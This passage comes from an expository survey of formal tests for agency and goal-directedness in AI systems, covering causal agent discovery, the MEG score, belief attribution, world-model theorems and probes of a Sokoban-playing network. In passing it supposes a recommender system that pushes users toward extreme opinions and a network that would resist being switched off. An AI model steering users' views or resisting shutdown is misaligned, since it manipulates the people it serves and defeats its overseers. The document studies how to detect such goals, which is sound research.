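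The experimenters then test which consequences the mouse values for their own sake. They cut the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. They also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been responding because its choice could help it get the cheese. The algorithm labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility, meaning something valued for itself, and assigns linked decisions and utilities to the same agent.

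Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under strong assumptions. Every agent must make the best possible choice after every change, and the experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

Kenton and co-authors worked through their examples on paper and did not test a trained network. One example shows why their test for agency could matter for safety. A system that recommends articles might push people toward extreme opinions because people with such opinions click more predictably. In 2021, Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other researchers proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no reason to change them. But suppose the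 model learned from past clicks. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model's predictions would be different, and so would the system's policy. The policy would therefore respond to how recommendations influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

### Frozen weights

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will go on switching it on whenever the room is cold. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, however, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks the same way. Reverse the controls of a network that steers a mouse, and with its weights frozen it will walk away from the cheese every time. Retraining would fix this. They conclude that the training process is an agent but the trained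 policy in general is not. (Enactive theorists, by contrast, count training against a network because it means that the network's norms came from outside.)

This conclusion fits current systems less well, because a system can adapt without changing its weights. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot controller with fixed weights that records its actions and their results, and uses this record as part of its input for the next attempt. Such a controller could in principle discover that someone had reversed its controls. A deployed model's weights can also change. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares fourteen ways for a language-model agent to learn from its own attempts. Some keep the attempts in the text the model reads, some use them to train a small addition to its weights, and some do both. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation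 as a matter of degree and speed. A species grows thicker fur over many generations, a person puts on a coat, and a language model can learn some things from its prompt.

Whether a network with fixed weights passes the test depends on what we call its policy, and the definition allows two readings. The policy could be the complete rule that maps everything the network has ever received as input to its next action. Learning from a failure doesn't change this rule, because the rule already covered that case. The policy could also be how the network acts on the current trial given what happened on earlier ones, and this changes constantly. The second reading seems more useful to anyone worried about harm, because a system that finds its way around an obstacle is no safer if its weights stayed fixed.

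Counting the training process as part of the agent can also lead to wrong predictions about the trained network. Take the maze network that goes to red objects because every door in training was red. If the training mazes had contained blue doors, training would have produced a network that goes to blue doors, so the algorithm would identify reaching doors as the goal of the network and its training together. That is what the engineers' procedure was aiming at, but it is the wrong prediction for the released network, which goes to red objects. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends the neutral word "policy" for a trained network unless there is a specific reason to think it is agentic.

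### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a further objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*: the same mouse can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the discovery algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no result. The paper instead proposes a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

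The goal takes the form of a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A goal alone doesn't tell us how good the mouse is at reaching it, so MacDermott and colleagues make a separate prediction for each level of success. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single choice, the predicted probability of action $d$ when the mouse sees $s$ is

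$$\pi_\beta(d\,|\,s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U|d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U|d',s]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U|d,s]$ is the utility the action can be expected to bring, and $\beta$ sets how closely the mouse sticks to its goal. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random. A large positive $\beta$ makes it choose the better action almost every time, and a large negative $\beta$ makes it choose the worse one. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the mouse's real policy $\pi$ best:

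$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\,|\,s) - \log\frac{1}{N}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, one adds up the terms, and the value of each move includes what it makes possible later.

Consider the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The formula predicts a move toward the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

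$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Guessing at random gives a log-probability of $\log\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the score is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, so its log-probability is 0 and the score is 0.69.

Utilities have no natural unit, so awarding 2 points for cheese instead of 1 should change nothing. But with $\beta$ fixed at 1, doubling the points would raise the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become keener. MEG avoids this because the best $\beta$ halves when the points double. The score stays the same when one multiplies the utility by any nonzero number or adds a constant to it.

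The score also stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by −1, which turns "get the cheese" into "avoid the cheese". A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and missing the cheese every time is no more likely by accident than finding it every time. They note that the score could be made negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. Anyone using the measure for safety should probably make this change, because otherwise a program that reliably deletes a user's files gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping them.

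The lowest possible score is zero, for completely random behaviour. The highest is the sum of $\log N$ over all the decisions, for a policy that is the only best (or only worst) one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two squares and 6.9 for ten such choices. A longer task allows a higher score because it gives the observer more evidence, so scores on different tasks aren't directly comparable.

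A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. For example, if the mouse can't change the weather, every policy gets the same utility from sunshine. The most random policy that achieves this utility then chooses actions purely by chance, so it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge between the start and the goal, and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. They first took a good policy and replaced a growing share of its moves with random ones. At a share of 10% the score for the true goal was 2.4, at 50% it was 0.20, and beyond that it was close to zero. They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four, and scored the best policy for each width:

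| Width of the goal | Score for the true goal | Highest score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly fell as the task got easier, though it rose slightly at the last step. It fell because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the mouse is trying. The right-hand column comes from a search over many utility functions. The search can miss the best one, which is probably why the column's first entry is lower than the score for the true goal.

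The two experiments together show that the measure could make a capable but careless system look as if it hardly had a goal. The best policy scored 37.8, but one with a random move in every ten scored 2.4. This is probably because of the cliff. A model with a single value of $\beta$ predicts very few mistakes where mistakes have serious consequences, but the random moves were just as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Later measures try to correct for what a system is able to do.

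Searching over goals also has a drawback, because any consistent behaviour is optimal for some goal if the goal can be chosen freely. The mouse that always goes left scores zero for cheese but 0.69 for "be on the left", although Orseau and colleagues' test would classify it as a device. MacDermott and colleagues limit the problem by fixing in advance which variables a goal may mention. They warn against including the system's own actions, since every deterministic policy would then get the highest score for doing exactly what it does. For the same reason, we would learn very little from scoring a language model on the text it produces.

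### Goals that cannot be missed

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise behavioural measures using three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. In each case, random behaviour is also the best behaviour, so a mouse behaving at random seems perfectly directed at its goal.

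The objection works against the idea as MacDermott and colleagues first state it in words, that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour well. Their formula avoids the objection by subtracting what chance would predict, so all three cases score zero. The proof about goals one can't affect covers the black hole too, because it only requires every policy to earn the same utility, and here they all do. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that it might not, since the mouse does affect its path. Orseau and colleagues' test has a similar safeguard, because a goal that every move serves predicts each move no better than chance.

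Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that zero is the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. This is true only in the trivial sense that none of them is goal-directed.

The objection is still right that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues agree, and describe the score as evidence about a goal. That evidence may be missing even when the mouse has the goal. Kenton and colleagues' test does better in this case, because experimenters can put cheese into the empty grid and watch what the mouse does. The score has the same limit when applied to networks. A network that would resist being switched off scores zero for the goal of staying on while nobody can switch it off.

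### How finely to state the goal

A mouse that moves toward cheese may want cheese, this piece of cheese, something to eat, or something to eat now. If every trial used the same kind of cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the same moves and get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the general problem. If we define a goal by a list of conditions, then add another condition that happened to hold every time, we can't tell from the behaviour which list is right. For example, a tennis player who wins by a wide margin may have wanted just to win, or to win by that margin.

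None of the three definitions solves this. The CliffWorld results even suggest that a search for the best-scoring goal can favour one that is too narrow. When the true goal was four squares wide, it scored 18.9, but the search found another goal that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted it better than the goal it was optimal for.

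Experimenters can settle particular cases by offering mozzarella or moving the cheddar away from the other cheeses, and Kenton and colleagues' method would show which change the mouse responds to. But they must first think of the difference and include it among their variables, as with the maze network's doors and red objects.

### Two mice

In a two-mouse version of the example, each mouse can smell the cheese at one end of the grid and see what the other is doing, and both move at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a diagram in which each mouse's decision is a cause of the other's. This makes a loop, which neither Kenton and colleagues nor MacDermott and colleagues allow among the ordinary variables.

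Dividing time into steps removes the loop, because each mouse then reacts to the other's previous move. One can score the first mouse while treating the second as part of its surroundings, like the wind in CliffWorld, but the second mouse learns and the wind doesn't. If the second mouse sees the first turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be relying on it to guess wrong. One can look for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing its strategy alone, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The objection limits what anyone can calculate for systems that constantly react to people and to each other, but it doesn't show that the mice lack goals or that the definitions are wrong.

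Kenton and colleagues allow decision rules to depend on one another, so their method can represent mice that learn each other's habits. It would find two agents if the mice compete, but it merges them into one if both benefit equally whichever mouse reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues regard this merging as an error to fix, though it may not always be one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts a group as a single agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts them successfully. For a team of programs working on one task, it could be more useful to count the team as one agent than to count each program separately.

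### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it. The designers of the tests concede that their results depend on the observer's model. Kenton and colleagues note that if the observer forgets to include the cheese as a variable, their algorithm will identify the mouse's position as its goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists four things an observer must choose before calling a system an agent: where the system ends, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead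 of the system.

That seems too strong. Once the observer has chosen the variables and the utility function, the mouse's score is fixed at 0.19. A car's speed also depends on what one measures it against, and it is still useful to know. The danger is that the observer may choose the variables badly and not notice. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures outright. They want researchers to state their assumptions, and would prefer to watch systems act in realistic simulations, where one can observe persistence or sensitivity to norms without first deciding what the goal is.

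### What a high score means for danger

The perfect mouse is harmless, even though it gets the highest MEG score that its situation allows. MEG does not measure how much a system can affect, whom its goal would hurt, or which limits it ignores in pursuing that goal. A high score does indicate that the system's results are unlikely to be accidental, and that it will probably keep getting them while conditions stay the same.

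The score can also give early warning of a distant goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the distant outcome. An observer who suspects that a system has a plan for next week can therefore look for signs that it is trying to bring about the state the plan requires tomorrow.

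The score is much less informative about behaviour in new conditions. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid. Kenton and colleagues' test is more relevant to dangerous optimization, because changing the effects of an action puts an obstacle in front of the system. A mouse that learns to walk left in order to slide right will also get past other obstacles, so this adaptation is evidence of persistence, though not of harm.

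Even an observer who knew an agent's goal completely couldn't predict all of its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each affects patients, and it always picks the one it expects to work better. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree about everything the AI has seen so far but favour opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage the AI expects from one treatment over the other could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

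In other cases an observer can rule out a harmful action in advance, and Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the condition requires

$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d'}(z, Y{=}0) > 1$$

Here $z$ is the new blood pressure level, $Y = 1$ is a good result and $Y = 0$ a bad one, $d$ is the better treatment, and $d'$ is the one to rule out. Each term is at most the share of patients on that treatment who already had this blood pressure. Even if $d$ had always worked for these patients and $d'$ never had, we could rule out $d'$ only if they made up more than half of the patients seen so far, averaged over the two treatments. Watching a system can therefore rule out things it might do in a new situation only if that situation was already common.

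## Simple machines that can be read as having beliefs

The tests on the mouse used only its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a way to check whether a machine can count as having beliefs and a goal. The check requires knowing how every input changes the machine's internal state and which output each state produces. An observer tries to assign a belief to each internal state so that, when the machine changes state, the beliefs change as a perfect reasoner's would.

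### A machine with one number inside

In their worked example, the machine's entire internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. At each step it produces output 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. It then receives one of two inputs, also labelled 1 and 2, and replaces $m$ with a new number $m'$. After output 2, the rule is

$$m' = \frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5m+60} \quad \text{(input 1)}, \qquad m' = \frac{12}{40-5m} - \frac{1}{5} \quad \text{(input 2)}$$

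and a similar pair of formulas applies after output 1. A machine that starts at 0.25 produces output 2. If it then receives input 2, it moves to $12/38.75 - 0.2 = 0.1097$. This is below the threshold, so its next output is 1. Nothing in this description mentions beliefs or goals.

Suppose the world is either good or bad, and the machine can't observe which. Let $m$ be the probability that the world is bad. Output 1 is a bold action, which gains 4 points in a good world and loses 4 in a bad one. Output 2 is a cautious action, which gains 3 points in a good world and nothing in a bad one. After a cautious action, a bad world stays bad with probability 0.5 and a good world turns bad with probability 0.4. Input 2 is a reassuring signal that arrives with probability 0.6 if the world is now good and 0.1 if it is now bad.

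A reasoner who starts out 25% sure that the world is bad, and acts cautiously, should expect it to be bad at the next step with probability

$$0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.425$$

If the reassuring signal then arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.425 \times 0.1}{0.425 \times 0.1 + 0.575 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.0425}{0.3875} = 0.1097$$

This is the number the machine moved to. The two calculations agree for every starting value and both inputs.

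The outputs fit the description too. If only the next payoff mattered, the bold action would be better whenever the probability of a bad world was below 0.2. The machine waits until it is below 0.1188, because near the threshold the bold action makes a bad world more likely at the next step and brings slightly less informative signals. In 1978 Sondik had shown that this threshold gives the best long-run result when later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. (Biehl and Virgo print the payoffs with the opposite sign and label them rewards, but the machine's outputs are optimal only if one treats the printed numbers as costs.)

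### What makes an interpretation consistent

For the general definition, the observer supplies an imagined world with hidden states $h$. A map $\psi$ assigns to each machine state $m$ a probability $\psi(h|m)$ for each hidden state. A model $\kappa(h', i\,|\,h, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves from $h$ to $h'$ and sends input $i$ when the machine takes action $a$. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input $i$ that the model allows moves the machine from $m$ to $m'$,

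$$\psi(h'|m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i\,|\,h, a)\,\psi(h|m)}{\sum_{h,h''} \kappa(h'', i\,|\,h, a)\,\psi(h|m)}$$

The right-hand side is what Bayes' rule requires, and the left-hand side is the belief assigned to the state the machine enters. To interpret the machine as an agent, the observer also specifies payoffs and requires the machine's output in every state to be the best action given the belief assigned to that state. Problems of this kind, in which one must act without seeing the state of the world directly, are called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

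This definition combines the two families of criteria. It treats the machine as a dynamical system and a belief as a way of describing how the machine's state changes, so nobody has to find a separate symbol inside it. Van Gelder and Bechtel disagreed about whether the angle of the governor's arms stands for the engine's speed. Under this definition, the question is instead whether the angle changes as a belief about the speed should. The internal state doesn't have to equal the probability. If the machine stored $m^2$, with its formulas changed to match, the observer could recover $m$ by taking the square root.

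The beliefs can also be false, because the definition compares the machine with an imagined world, not its real surroundings. If someone generated its inputs by tossing a coin, the machine would still update its probability of a bad world correctly according to its own model. It also never receives the points, which exist only in the interpretation. But its updates must follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a trained network that approximates the rule well would still fail the test.

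### Regulators and doorstops

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. A Braitenberg vehicle, a small cart whose light sensors drive its wheels directly, seems to be a counterexample, because it can steer toward a lamp without any obvious model of lamps. The paper also proved less than its title claimed. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that some best regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could prescribe the same action in every state.

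Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, using a simpler kind of belief. A belief is now a set of states that the environment might be in, without probabilities. Time moves in steps and nothing happens by chance. The observer chooses a "good set" $G$ of combined states $(x, y)$ of the machine and its environment that count as success. The machine is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. The belief assigned to machine state $x$ is

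$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}$$

which means all the environment states that can occur together with $x$ in $R$. Virgo and colleagues prove that a machine is a good regulator exactly when the beliefs assigned in this way update consistently, always imply that the goal is currently met, and are not empty in every state.

A thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees or above and on at 19 or below. The system can then cycle through four states: on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and on at 19. If these four make up $R$, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees while the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 while it is off. If the thermostat reads 21 while the heater is on, a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21 degrees.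 The thermostat turns the heater off, and its new belief is "20 or 21", which is true but less precise, and the definition allows this loss of information.

The observer's choices affect which belief the thermostat is read as having. If anything from 18 to 22 degrees counts as success, the observer can also choose a larger $R$. With that choice, the same thermostat in the same room is read as believing, while the heater is on, that the temperature is between 18 and 21 degrees.

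A doorstop is also a good regulator, but it has only one state, so its belief about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call its model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, and place many simple robots in between. They haven't yet worked out how to measure a system's distance from the trivial case, so we can't use the theorem to decide which Braitenberg vehicles have a model worth mentioning.

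The good set may also consist of states of the machine itself, such as a range of body temperatures. An organism that regulates itself therefore has a model of its surroundings in this sense. Virgo and colleagues suggest that enactive theorists could choose as the good set all the states in which the system still exists. This would give the observer a biological reason for choosing that set, but the observer would still have to choose $R$ and decide where the system ends.

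### Too many readings

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be interpreted in this way. They consider only a system's behaviour, meaning how likely each output is after any sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment with a success signal that the system can't see. An interpretation fits if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. One reason every system fits some interpretation is that the observer can imagine an environment where success doesn't depend on what the system does, which makes all behaviours equally good.

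That interpretation is empty, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when an interpretation makes one behaviour the only best one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that this is possible exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. For any deterministic system, one can imagine an environment that tests it in every situation and in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. For example, a program that prints the same word whatever anyone types is the only optimal solution to a problem designed around it.

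Unless memory is limited, some deterministic behaviour does at least as well as a random one, because random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. If a system goes left or right on a coin toss, its chance of success is halfway between that of always going left and that of always going right, so one of these must do at least as well. With limited memory, random behaviour can do better. For example, a driver who has to take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether they have passed the first, will fail if they always turn off or never turn off. If they toss a coin at each exit, they succeed a quarter of the time.

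McGregor and colleagues think their result casts doubt on tests like Orseau and colleagues', which try to separate agents from other systems by their behaviour. This is a good objection to any test that only checks whether some goal fits, but Orseau and colleagues started from a short list of possible goals and measured how well those goals predicted behaviour. The goal "do exactly what this system does" takes as long to state as the behaviour, so it gives no shorter way to predict it. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank interpretations, and suspect that the solution involves limits on memory and computation.

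*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a broader version of the objection, arguing that each condition Barandiaran and colleagues proposed depends on one of four choices in an observer's frame of reference: boundary, causal variables, goals and adaptation. An observer could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole network, including the random number generator, or around only the last few layers. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of 20 degrees. A fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself has to change.

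The argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and enactive theorists can partly answer it. A bacterium builds its own membrane, so it has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. But a self-made boundary doesn't settle every case. The paper uses Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on what the person is doing. Trained networks don't build a boundary, so the enactive answer doesn't apply to them.

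### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is another attempt to connect persistence with belief. It applies to systems that stay distinct from their surroundings over time, and describes their internal states as encoding probabilities about what is outside. These probabilities change in a way that reduces a measure of surprise. As a criterion of agency, the principle would combine an enactive starting point with the beliefs that the intentional stance requires.

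This approach has the same problem that the doorstop example raises, because its conditions are so general. McGregor and colleagues note that its supporters have assigned mental states to non-biological physical systems since their earliest papers. Meeting its conditions therefore can't be enough to distinguish a bacterium from much simpler things.

Work on the principle usually looks for a single privileged set of beliefs, tied to the environment where the system actually or typically is. This reduces the number of possible interpretations, but Biehl and Virgo point out that if the observer derives the model from the system's real surroundings, the system can't have a wrong model. A useful criterion of danger has to allow for wrong models, because a network can learn assumptions in training that fail in other environments. Some later versions let the model differ from the surroundings, but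 the observer must then choose among models again.

### What a capable agent must contain

Some theorems use what a system can do to derive what an observer must be able to find in it. These theorems concern world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous, since people use it for video generators and simulators as well as for predictive models. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it to mean an estimate of the probability $p$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for every $a$, $s$ and $s'$.

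They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent's choices involve no chance. Someone gives it a goal made up of at most $n$ subgoals in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate each probability with an error of at most

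$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer estimates the probability by offering the agent bets. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor, whose chosen move succeeds with probability 0.75, gets a hundred tries. With its first action it must commit to one of two goals, "at most $r$ successes" or "more than $r$ successes". A perfect agent chooses "more than $r$" while $r$ is below 75 and switches at 75, the median number of successes. The observer repeats the bet with different values of $r$ and uses the switching point to estimate the probability to within about a hundredth. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error grows with $\delta$.

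If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error for the icy floor is at most 0.065. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore achieve almost every goal without learning how likely rare accidents are.

The result also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only outcomes that must occur immediately after its first action, an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

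Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions by extending it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe. For random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half and the estimate is less accurate. McGregor and colleagues found that a random behaviour is never the only best one for any goal, but an observer can still extract a model from it.

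Richens and Everitt consider new environments instead of new goals. Their agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, like a doctor who assesses a patient's risk. The best decision must depend on how the environment works. The agent is told how the environment has changed, for example that everyone on a new ward has received a certain drug. It must then decide nearly as well as possible without retraining. It must do this for every "local" change to every variable, and for random mixtures of such changes. A change is local if it alters the variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on other variables.

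For almost all tasks of this kind, an observer who knows what counts as a good result can use the agent's decisions to work out how the variables that affect the result cause one another, and how strongly. This causal model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. A causal model contains more information than the probabilities in the other theorem, which don't generally show whether one variable causes another when both change in the same step.

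| Result | What the system can do | What an observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | Stay within a chosen set of states, in a world without chance | Attribute beliefs that update consistently, though perhaps trivial ones |
| Richens and Everitt | Decide almost optimally after any known local change to the environment | Recover an approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieve nearly as many multi-step goals as the best possible agent | Recover approximate probabilities of what each action leads to |

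In all three results, "contains a model" means that an observer can attribute a model to the system or extract one from it. None of the results shows that the system uses a representation. An agent that consisted of an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it by offering bets. But no entry in the table stands for a probability, and the agent never calculates one. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a model but do not claim that the agent plans with it.

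Nobody could build such a table for a complicated environment, so a network of ordinary size that achieves many different goals probably uses something like a model. This is a reasonable guess about efficiency, but confirming it requires evidence from inside the network.

The theorems also don't apply to every dangerous system. The maze network that heads for red objects fails when the doors are blue, so it isn't robust enough for Richens and Everitt's result, but it could still be very good at reaching the wrong objects. Where the assumptions hold, the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Richens and colleagues hope that people could use such models to check an agent's plans in environments they don't understand well.

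### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who has seen an agent in only one environment can't recover this much of its causal model. Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI chooses whatever its own causal model predicts will work best, and that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the training environment. Even then, the observer can't tell which of two treatments their example medical AI would favour for patients whose blood pressure a second drug had fixed. They prove that this uncertainty can shrink if the observer also has records from other environments, in which experimenters have fixed some of the same variables. Richens and Everitt's theorem is the extreme case, in which the records cover every local change and only weak links in the causal model remain hidden.

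The observer's uncertainty grows if the AI knows that something has changed but not how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did before. Uncertainty also grows if the AI has learned a substitute goal. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure indicates a healthy patient. The advantage the AI expects from one treatment over the other could then lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82, rather than from −0.4 to 0.8. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's notion relates to the official measure, the AI's record provides no information about its choice.

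Some of the AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the familiar environment. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been equally good had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour is always compatible both with believing that its decision is fair in this sense and with believing that it is far from fair.

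An AI's record reveals some of its beliefs about harm but not others. Suppose an AI chooses between two treatments that each help half of all patients, and a treatment harms a patient if it doesn't help but the other would have. The AI might believe that both treatments help the same half, so its choice harms nobody, or that they help opposite halves, so either choice harms half of its patients. Both beliefs predict the same results for each treatment, so the AI's record in that environment can't show which one it holds.

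## Finding plans and goals inside game-playing networks

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible long before the mistake is obvious. Researchers often use the game to study planning for this reason.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of a network that plays Sokoban. The network has no programmed search procedure and no separate model of the game, unlike programs such as Google DeepMind's MuZero, which choose moves by running such a procedure on a learned model. In training, it earned 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.01 per move. After 250 million moves, it solved 97.3% of levels it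 had never seen.

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. A network might instead rely on many rules of thumb that produce behavior that only looks like planning.

The board has 8 by 8 squares, four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers, each an 8-by-8 grid with 32 numbers in every square. In each round of updates, called a "tick", all three layers update the numbers in every square based on the board, the numbers' previous values, the neighbouring squares and the other layers. The network runs three ticks before every move and carries the numbers over to the next move. It is therefore recurrent, like the one Beer and Williams evolved, but far larger.

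### Reading a route from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square of the board: the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction in which the player will next enter it. Each answer can be up, down, left, right or never. Because these facts concern the future, the researchers had to let the network finish a level before they knew the right answers.

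They then trained probes to predict the answers from the activations. A probe for one square sees only the 32 numbers in the matching square of one layer, and adds them up with a different set of weights for each answer. Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

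where $P$ is the share of the squares labelled "left", for example, that really are "left", and $R$ is the share of the real "left" squares that the probe finds. For the second layer, the averages over the five answers are:

| What the probe predicts | Activations, one square | Board, one square | Activations, 3 by 3 squares | Board, 3 by 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
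| Where the player will go | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The board columns show how well a probe does when it must work out the answer from the positions of the walls and boxes. Probes that read the network's activations do better, which suggests that the network has already computed the answer. Giving these probes a wider view improves them very little, so most of the information about a square is in the matching square of the layer.

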